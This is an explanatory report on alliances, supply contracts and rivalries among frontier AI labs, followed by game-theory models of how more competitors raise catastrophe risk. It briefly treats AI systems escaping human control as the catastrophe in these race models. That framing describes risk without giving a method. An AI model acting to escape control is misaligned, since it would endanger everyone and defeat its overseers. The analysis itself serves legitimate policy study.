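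Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the most surprising of these links, because SpaceX owns a competing lab. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, while Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, its long-standing partner, averages about $11 billion a year. However, either side can cancel the SpaceX contract, so Anthropic cannot rely on it as much as the amount suggests.

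Using several suppliers gives a lab some bargaining power. Software written for one chip usually needs substantial work before it runs well on another, and a lab that has already done this work can move its computing to another supplier if prices rise. Forkast lists capacity for Anthropic from Amazon, Google, SpaceX, AMD and Azure, as well as Nvidia hardware at a site in Norway. Minimum commitments limit this bargaining power, because a lab still has to honour them after it finds a cheaper supplier.

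Anthropic also relies increasingly on the giants to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses buy models through their existing cloud accounts, supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud giant therefore influences a lab as both a supplier and a sales channel, whatever its voting rights.

Investors seem to have little formal control over Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern Anthropic. Google and Amazon could pressure the company through funding terms or access to computing, but they cannot simply vote its leaders out.

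### When companies cut off their rivals

Companies have been most willing to restrict a customer's access when a competitor was about to buy that customer. In June 2025, after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy the AI coding company Windsurf, Anthropic, an important supplier to Windsurf, cut much of the company's access to Claude. OpenAI's purchase then fell through.

OpenAI was in a similar position a year later. SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and would not provide any new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

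OpenAI had some grounds for that concern. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to the *Forbes* headline that OpenAI linked, xAI had trained models on OpenAI's data through distillation. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision. IDC (2026), a market research firm, said the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The two motives are hard to separate, because a company that expects a rival to copy its models has both contractual and competitive reasons to object.

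The cut-off never took full effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

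Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf and continued to supply it after SpaceX took over. IDC considers access to SpaceX's computing a plausible reason. The size of the contract fits that explanation, but it is an outside inference. Cursor also gave Anthropic access to many programmers, and Anthropic might have wanted to keep those customers even without the SpaceX deal.

Customers have little legal protection in such disputes. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers help customers who want to leave but not those whose provider drops them. Cursor's users could still have connected to OpenAI through their own accounts at standard prices. A company that builds its product on one lab's model has fewer options.

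Choosing a preferred lab is a milder form of separation. In October 2025 Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic, made Claude a preferred model for Agentforce customers in regulated industries such as finance and health care. That same week, it announced a wider partnership with OpenAI. A large software company usually has more to gain from offering several models than from siding with one lab, because its customers disagree about which model is best.

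### What competition authorities have done

FTC staff identified three risks in the partnerships they studied. A giant might limit other labs' access to computing or talent, a lab might find it too expensive to leave its partner, and a giant might use confidential information to build competing products. The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later, dissented from part of the report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

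The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships under its merger rules and did not open a full investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it decided that Anthropic's UK business was too small for the rules to cover Amazon's investment. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The European Commission had reached a similar view of Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2024.

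These decisions expose a gap in merger law, which generally covers only deals that give one company control or significant influence over another. An investor can hold non-voting shares and still supply most of a lab's computing, sell its models and see its confidential plans. The decisions establish only that these deals fell outside merger review rules, not that they were harmless.

European authorities have since paid more attention to the cloud market. In July 2025, a UK inquiry recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. That November, the European Commission began investigating whether those businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large digital platforms. Such rules could make it easier for a lab to change providers, but they would not by themselves prevent a lab from committing $100 billion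 to a single provider.

### How far "rival camps" is accurate

The labs compete to sell similar models and products to the same programmers and businesses, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to deny a competitor access. But few of the camps have separate supply chains. Microsoft invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic and rents computing to both, so it belongs to both camps. Google and SpaceX each have a largely self-contained business, from data centres to finished products, yet both rent computing to Anthropic.

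Shared investors could soften the rivalry, because an investor with shares in two labs gains less when one takes business from the other. The effect depends on the size of the stakes. Microsoft's full $5 billion would have bought about 1.3% of Anthropic at the $380 billion valuation of February 2026. If OpenAI took customers worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, Microsoft would gain $270 million through its 27% share of OpenAI and lose only $13 million through its share of Anthropic. On these figures, Microsoft has almost no reason as a shareholder to ask OpenAI to compete less.

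Supply contracts give companies a stronger reason to cooperate. SpaceX would risk losing $15 billion a year if it shut Anthropic out of its data centres, and Anthropic would risk losing computing capacity if it withdrew Claude from SpaceX's coding tool. This dependence may keep each company's products available to the other's customers, but it gives neither a reason to develop its next model more slowly.

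The contracts probably increase the pressure on labs to grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's April 2026 agreement linked up to $20 billion of further investment to milestones. Such a lab has to keep attracting customers, and it still owes much of the money if it delays a model to do more safety work. It can try to renegotiate, as OpenAI and Microsoft have done repeatedly since the start of 2025, but it would then depend on the goodwill of a company that may also be a competitor.

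## How have commentators described the split?

Commentators widely agree that the AI industry has split, but they disagree about where. Some group companies by their chips, and others by their business partners, their side in an old quarrel between founders, or their stance on open weights. Each account also suggests that different people should act.

Much of the writing about hardware comes from investors deciding which shares to buy. Sorting companies into two tidy groups is convenient for that purpose, so their commentary shows how people describe the split but does not prove that it exists.

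### By hardware and money

After Google's Gemini 3 model rose to the top of the rankings in late 2025, investors began to sort stocks by camp. On 25 November, Cara (2025) described two "Kingdoms" in *$GOOG vs $NVDA The “Two Kingdoms” of AI Infrastructure*. Nvidia's kingdom sells chips to almost every large technology company, and its main advantage is CUDA, the software most AI developers already use to program those chips. Google's kingdom runs on its own TPUs.

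Within three weeks, other investors had divided the companies by AI lab instead. *OpenAI Vs. Google* (6 December 2025) and *The Great Split in the AI Market* (12 December 2025) both set a "Google Complex" against an "OpenAI Complex". In the second, fuller version, the Google group consists of Alphabet, Broadcom and several makers of electronic components. The OpenAI group includes Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave, and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

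The reasoning was mostly about cash. Alphabet's operations had brought in $151.4 billion over the past year, about twice its capital spending, while HSBC estimated that OpenAI could lose close to $500 billion through 2030. Companies that had promised to build for OpenAI therefore depended on a customer that might not be able to pay. SoftBank's shares fell nearly 40% in November. Fortune (2025) described the mood on Wall Street as "OpenAI is down, and Alphabet Inc. is up." Shares that fall together show that investors see a common risk, but suppliers can share a risky customer without acting as an alliance.

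OpenAI's side has not clearly weakened, nor has Google's clearly pulled ahead, as this account would predict. SiliconANGLE's *Why Nvidia maintains its moat and Gemini won’t kill OpenAI* (2025) called both Nvidia's decline and Google's coming victory overstated. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was ahead of Google on the Artificial Analysis index but behind it on Arena. The companies also don't fit neatly into two camps. *The Great Split in the AI Market* mentions that OpenAI had hired Broadcom to help build its own chips, and that Meta, a large Nvidia customer, was negotiating to use Google's TPUs. Anthropic uses both groups' chips and belongs to neither.

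*Davos was the tell*, published in January 2026 by the anonymous investor newsletter Neural Foundry, divided the labs differently. It called Google and Anthropic "compute sovereigns" and OpenAI and xAI "GPU tenants", which depended almost entirely on Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). It argued that more supply would not end the tenants' dependence, because labs respond to extra chips with bigger plans. The shortage would then return, and in the meantime the tenants' software and habits would become harder to move to other chips. As a result, the newsletter argued, Nvidia's allocation of chips would increasingly determine when the tenants could release their models.

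"Sovereign" always overstated Anthropic's independence, since the company rents nearly everything, though it can choose among suppliers. By the summer the labels had almost reversed. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had spare chips because its older Grok models were no longer competitive, and it rented the chips to both supposed sovereigns, Anthropic and Alphabet. Alphabet designs excellent chips but doesn't have enough of them. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, according to *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from July 2026. That is about four times the price in an ordinary five-year contract, according to a reader's comment under the essay that cites SemiAnalysis.

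On this account, a lab should protect itself by finding a second supplier. A regulator who accepted this view would look at Nvidia and the large cloud providers first, then the labs.

### By access

In late August 2026 the investor Tunguz argued that the frontier market was dividing into "closed camps", with labs picking partners, cutting off rivals and limiting access to their strongest models. Salesforce had just made Claude the default model in its Agentforce and Slack products. OpenAI had given notice to Cursor. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, only to companies it had approved, and OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

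Even open-weight models were starting to come with conditions. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies that host the model for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using it commercially. Tunguz concluded that access to frontier models had become scarcer than money, and that business customers would have to bargain for the right to change models.

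These cases have different causes. OpenAI's notice to Cursor concerned a rival's new subsidiary, whereas a lab that fears misuse may restrict a model that is good at finding security flaws. Tunguz also counts an outage of Claude Fable 5, for which the government was largely responsible. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

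Tunguz's account fits the rationing of the strongest models better than it fits alliances between companies. If the camps were really becoming closed, customers would have to choose one and cut-offs would last. But Cursor never fully lost OpenAI's models, and Salesforce works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Business leaders told Axios in April that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any model so that they could switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026).

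Nvidia is the main exception in Tunguz's account. It has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. Tunguz interprets this as a defence against its cloud customers, since models that anyone can run keep demand for chips from depending on a few labs. Nvidia also invests in Anthropic, whose models are closed. On this view, responsibility falls on customers, who should keep the ability to switch, and on governments, which already decide who may use some models.

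### A quarrel between founders

In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, Murgia traced the race towards ever more powerful models to a "deep schism" between OpenAI and Anthropic. She sought to explain why the labs hurry, while the investors wanted to know which companies would win.

Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Harvey's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (March 2026) described the split as a personal falling-out that became ideological. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war*, published the same month, put more weight on the two labs' leaders' ideas about how to balance safety against faster progress.

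The most detailed account is by Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed more than 150 people. 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, summarises it for Chinese readers. In 2017, when OpenAI badly needed money, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed auctioning the rights to its future AGI to governments, reasoning that governments would eventually take such technology from private companies anyway. In an email that December, Dario Amodei objected that the plan would intensify an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

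Amodei's distrust of Sam Altman grew as he came to believe that Altman had misled him, for example by giving him an incomplete list of the customers approved to test GPT-3. During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei fought to keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The quarrel was therefore partly about racing other AI developers, so it is hard to separate personal dislike from disagreement over policy.

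Some direct evidence indicates that the rivalry speeds up releases. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the boom in generative AI might have come later without it. According to the copy of the report in Inside Retail, rumours of an Anthropic chatbot in mid-November 2022 led Altman to order one as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Around late 2024, Amodei in turn moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

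These episodes, described by unnamed insiders, show each lab reacting to the other. But other rivals have had the same effect, so the episodes do not show that the schism was necessary to produce it. Altman reportedly issued a "code red" memo after Google launched Gemini 3, and OpenAI's founders felt pressure from DeepMind years before Anthropic existed. Murgia's explanation also leaves out Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs, all of which could compete without a grudge against Altman or Amodei.

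The split between OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes extends to politics. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in war, Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies, but OpenAI endorsed a milder version in July 2026.

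That same month, however, The Information reported that the two "arch enemies" were lobbying together in Washington. They wanted government reviews of new models to cover Meta and SpaceXAI too, while some of those rivals thought the government should focus on the two leaders. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published very similar proposals. The labs have also tested each other's models for safety, according to Fortune (2026).

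If the quarrel were the main cause of the race, the two chief executives and their boards could do the most to slow it by making peace, though their agreement would not bind other labs.

### "Open" against "safe"

Two open letters in July 2026 led commentators to divide the industry into supporters of "open" and "safe" AI. The earlier one, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. Its first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signers asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models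 creates single points of failure.

Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that the other letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July with the signatures of more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reduced the dispute to whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the employees who signed the second letter fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

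In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an essay published by the news site Truthout on 1 September, Scott (2026) argues that the two letters are compatible. Scott writes that they concern different levels of the industry and together lead to a "two-tier arrangement", in which downloadable models would spread through workplaces and public services while a few companies would keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them. According to Scott, this requires no secret agreement because both groups of signers take private ownership for granted.

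Scott's best evidence is that anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips and data centres to run it, and that the companies that dominate those markets (Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google) all signed the Open Weights letter. However, a lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded, and Scott accepts that this may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence.

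Scott also accepts that coordinated restraint may be necessary. He objects that *Pacing the Frontier* leaves open who would decide when to slow down, and what would stop the largest labs from shaping rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Whether pacing would entrench the leaders depends on those details. For example, a limit on only the largest training runs would mostly restrict the leaders.

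Scott warns against treating the letters as the work of separate blocs, because several companies appear on both sides. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the Open Weights letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models.

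The table compares four labs along the dividing lines that commentators have drawn. The entries on *Pacing the Frontier* come from the newsletter of one of its signatories, Anthropic co-founder Clark.

| Lab | Google or OpenAI complex (December 2025) | Sovereign or tenant (January 2026) | Open Weights letter | Staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Sovereign | Signed within days | Yes |
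| OpenAI | OpenAI | Tenant | Signed within days | Yes |
| Anthropic | Neither | Sovereign | Did not sign | Yes |
| Meta | Neither | Not classified | Signed at launch | Yes |

Each column groups the companies differently. Google and OpenAI are opponents in the accounts based on hardware, but both support open weights. Anthropic sides with Google on chips and is alone in its position on the letter. The columns would be much more alike if the industry consisted of two stable blocs.

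The Internet Governance Project finds a similar overlap in ideas. Many of the same companies argue both that AI may escape human control, which is a reason to slow down, and that America must beat China, which is a reason to speed up. The project considers Anthropic especially inconsistent, because an international slowdown would need China's cooperation and Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The two positions can coexist, though, if a government tries to preserve its lead while negotiating.

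Signers of the Open Weights letter want legislators to refrain from imposing restrictions, whereas in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees call for the US government to lead. Scott would give workers and the wider public a say in who owns AI and whether institutions use it at all. Some critics suspect that calls for restraint hide a wish for less competition. Doctorow (2026) makes this charge in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, but Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel.

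### Warring states and Trojan horses

*The Warring States Period* is named after the centuries when rival kingdoms fought for control of ancient China. It describes ten large labs, five American, four Chinese and one French, with no lasting camps. According to the essay, the lead keeps changing because Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can fund repeated attempts with money from their other businesses. Profits from selling models should therefore be thin, and labs will have to keep customers through distribution and convenience.

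Events since July fit this account better than a two-way split. Google has lost the lead it held on some rankings in December 2025, and Meta has come close to the top on Arena. The essay also predicted that Chinese labs would attach commercial conditions to their open models, and Zhipu did so about a month later.

As an exception, the author allows that a lab whose models greatly accelerated AI research might pull away from the rest for good, and that a government might then nationalise it. The historical comparison suggests a similar ending, since the state of Qin conquered all its rivals in 221 BC. The author advises investors to be selective about which suppliers they back.

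Katja Grace questions whether getting ahead is worth it, which other commentators mostly take for granted. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published on the AI Impacts blog on 2 April, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when each horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing does not mean that racing is in their interest. When companies say they have to accept great risks because others are racing, their argument holds only if racing is also in their interest.

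Suppose the horse holds either treasure worth 10 to a city or soldiers who would do 90 in damage, and p is the chance of soldiers. Pulling in the horse has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. If a city that leaves the horse outside loses 10 because its neighbours get ahead, the threshold rises to 20%, so competition justifies taking a larger risk but not an unlimited one.

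The comparison is less reassuring if soldiers from one city's horse would go on to attack all the others. A city that kept its gates shut would still be in danger, so it would gain less from holding back alone and more from persuading its neighbours to stop. This does not undermine Grace's practical point that people give up on coordination too early when they assume their rivals are bound to race. That assumption could be wrong for any of the labs, whichever camp commentators put them in.

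## Does adding competitors make the race more dangerous?

Grace's cities might all be safer if they left the wooden horses outside, but each can still have a reason to pull its own horse in. Game theory studies situations like this, where the outcome depends on everyone's choices. Its standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no participant could improve on for itself by changing only its own, even though the result may be bad for everyone.

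In three models of this kind, published between 2013 and November 2026, adding labs mostly raises the risk of catastrophe. In a fourth, by an economist who also worked on one of the three, two competitors are more dangerous than ten. The difference comes largely from how much of the danger each lab still takes into account as others join the race. All the models use assumed numbers, so they are more useful for explaining why the number of labs could matter than for measuring how much it does.

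### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined N labs competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has an ability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so the lab with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

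A lab's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a catastrophe, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a lab does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. When μ is high, ability usually decides the race, so labs gain little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no lab knows anyone's ability, including its own. All labs then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/N. If one lab reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e on average, so the lab gains εse/μ. The extra risk matters only if the lab wins, so it costs ε/N. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

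se/μ = 1/N, so s = μ/(eN)

If μ is at least eN, the N labs choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(eN), which for μ = 1 and e = 1 is 50% with two labs and 80% with five. Each new rival makes a lab less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter, while the benefit of skipping precautions stays the same.

The result depends on what labs know about each other's ability. If each lab knows only its own ability, strong labs can take precautions, while weak ones take risks to catch up. If all abilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% probability of catastrophe. The table gives the risk for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

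| What each lab knows | Two labs, e = 1 | Five labs, e = 1 | Two labs, e = 0.5 | Five labs, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More labs and more enmity raise the risk in every row of the table. Adding labs lowers the risk in one case outside the table, when ability matters a great deal and each lab knows only its own ability. Only weak labs take risks in that case, and a weak lab is less likely to win when there are more labs. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two labs to 1.3% with five.

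In this model, the race is always safest when labs know nothing about anyone's ability. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, found that public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck also matters, public information is often safer, because labs that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to cut corners, though labs that discover they are close still compete recklessly. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the close labs, since their best models were almost level in October.

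Emery and his co-authors also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The race becomes more dangerous as the losers' precautions matter more, partly because losers tend to be weaker labs that take more risks, and partly because every lab can rely on the others to be careful.

### Why labs might race towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each lab divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a lab's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when more labs share a fixed total budget, a larger part of that budget goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

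A lab can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only while the number of labs stays below a critical level. Beyond that, AGI is so dangerous that even the first lab to reach it should expect to lose, yet the labs keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

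Suppose, as in the Trojan horse example, that AGI has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Its maker gains 10 if it is safe, and every lab loses 90 if it is not. The lab that builds it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, while a lab that watches a rival build it can expect −0.2 × 90 = −18. Every lab would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0. But if someone is going to build it anyway, each lab is 8 better off winning the race than losing it.

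A lab that joins such a race and has a one-in-four chance of winning improves its expected payoff from −18 to −16. But if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 22%, it would do better to stay out. The argument therefore applies best to a crowded race, where one more lab adds little danger. A lab without rivals would stop, because nobody else would build AGI in its place.

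*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

These results offer one explanation for why AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the race. They are also relevant to Doctorow's suspicion that calls for restraint are really meant to reduce competition. A lab that expects the race to leave it worse off has a selfish reason to want a common rule, even if the rule would hurt its rivals no more than it hurts the lab. The model cannot show which motive any particular executive has.

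If every lab has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner. Below the critical number of labs, it is also safer, because the labs put some of the extra money into safety, but above that number it is more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore delay AGI in a small industry but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

According to UChicago Harris, if one lab commits to a slower and safer approach and its rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down as well, which can leave every lab better off.

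### What makes a lab accept a month of delay?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much a delay must reduce the danger for a competing lab to accept it. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

The model has N identical labs. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower development leaves more time for safety research. In the main scenario, a year of this research reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

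A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one also wins the extra profit from commercial leadership, Π. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it, and κ measures how much a head start helps. At κ = 0.075, being one month ahead raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and being a year ahead multiplies them by 2.5. Labs also prefer to receive money sooner, so each month of waiting reduces its value by a fraction r.

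V, the benefit of waiting, is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the whole industry takes one month longer. Cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over time, so 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If V is 1%, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Now suppose one lab considers waiting a month while its rivals go ahead. The effects below are fractions of the lab's expected payoff.

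- The danger falls by V/N, because each lab creates one Nth of the industry's hazard.
- The lab loses r because it receives its payoff later.
- Its chance of winning the prize, initially 1/N, falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB).

Waiting is worthwhile if the benefit is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition:

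V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay must meet. If a common rule made all the labs wait together, the threshold would be only r. The danger would then fall by the full V, and no lab would lose its place in the race.

Two forces raise the hurdle above r. One is the hazard externality. A lab's speed endangers every lab's business, but the lab counts only the danger to its own, which turns r into Nr. The other is the contest for the prize. Each lab gains if it takes the prize from a rival, but the labs as a group gain nothing, since one of them will win it anyway.

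With r = 0.25% a month and Π = 3B, the hurdle for three labs is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 8.25%. Each lab increases its research until V reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle leads to faster development.

| Situation | Hazard externality and discounting (Nr) | Contest | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
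| Three labs | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a fifth lab would not raise the probability above 81%, because four labs already spend everything on research except the 5% set aside for safety. They can stop serving customers because the model leaves out the income customers provide during the takeoff period, but no real lab could afford to do so. The result for four labs therefore probably exaggerates how much real labs would spend on research.

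Neither the contest for the prize nor the hazard externality alone would make the labs race this fast. If the prize did not depend on speed, three labs would face a 12% risk instead of 75%. Removing the contest first therefore achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk reduction that a common rule would, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

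### If one lab slows down, or all of them publish

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. Suppose one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the level under a common rule. It then hardly competes for the prize, so its two rivals have slightly less reason to hurry and cut their research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the lab cuts its research only to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

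Rivals may not respond to a small cut, or may even speed up. In Gan's model, where Π is the prize and N is the number of labs, they slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is the value of Π/B in the main scenario, so a small cut has no effect on rivals. With four labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times B. The helpful response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect is therefore less certain in a crowded race.

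Full publication would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every lab immediately published whatever it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, bringing the payoff closer and adding to the danger in the same proportion. The hurdle would fall to r, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

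This does not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where public information usually makes the race more dangerous. The labs in that paper learn only how strong their rivals are, which does not make them stronger, while the labs in Gan's model receive the findings themselves.

Real open-weight models are far from this ideal. Labs often release them late, which leaves time for a head start, and users can run a model without learning how it was trained. A lab could also publish some of its research and keep the rest to get ahead. Gan points out that foreign rivals would benefit from published findings too. In this analysis, catastrophe comes from the labs' own systems escaping control, so the result leaves out the risk that people would use published findings to cause harm.

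In the model, more safety research lowers the risk, but the labs respond by racing harder. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the three labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if they spent the same on safety under a common rule. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

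### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% figure for three labs is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18-month takeoff period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that the three labs would spend half their compute on research, and chose κ so that the model produced that share. Gan then calculated the figures of 53% for two labs and 81% for four from these assumptions.

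Gan also fitted the model with a lower risk for three racing labs, 25%. A common rule would then reduce the risk to 3.8%, preventing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Without the rule, the hurdle is 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle with it. The contest explains 44% of the gap on average, less than before.

If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs choose to spend half their compute on research. This is a problem because the typical AI researcher in the surveys Gan cites puts the risk at 5% to 10%. However, those surveys did not ask about an 18-month takeoff, and Gan reasonably expects the risk to be higher in that case than overall.

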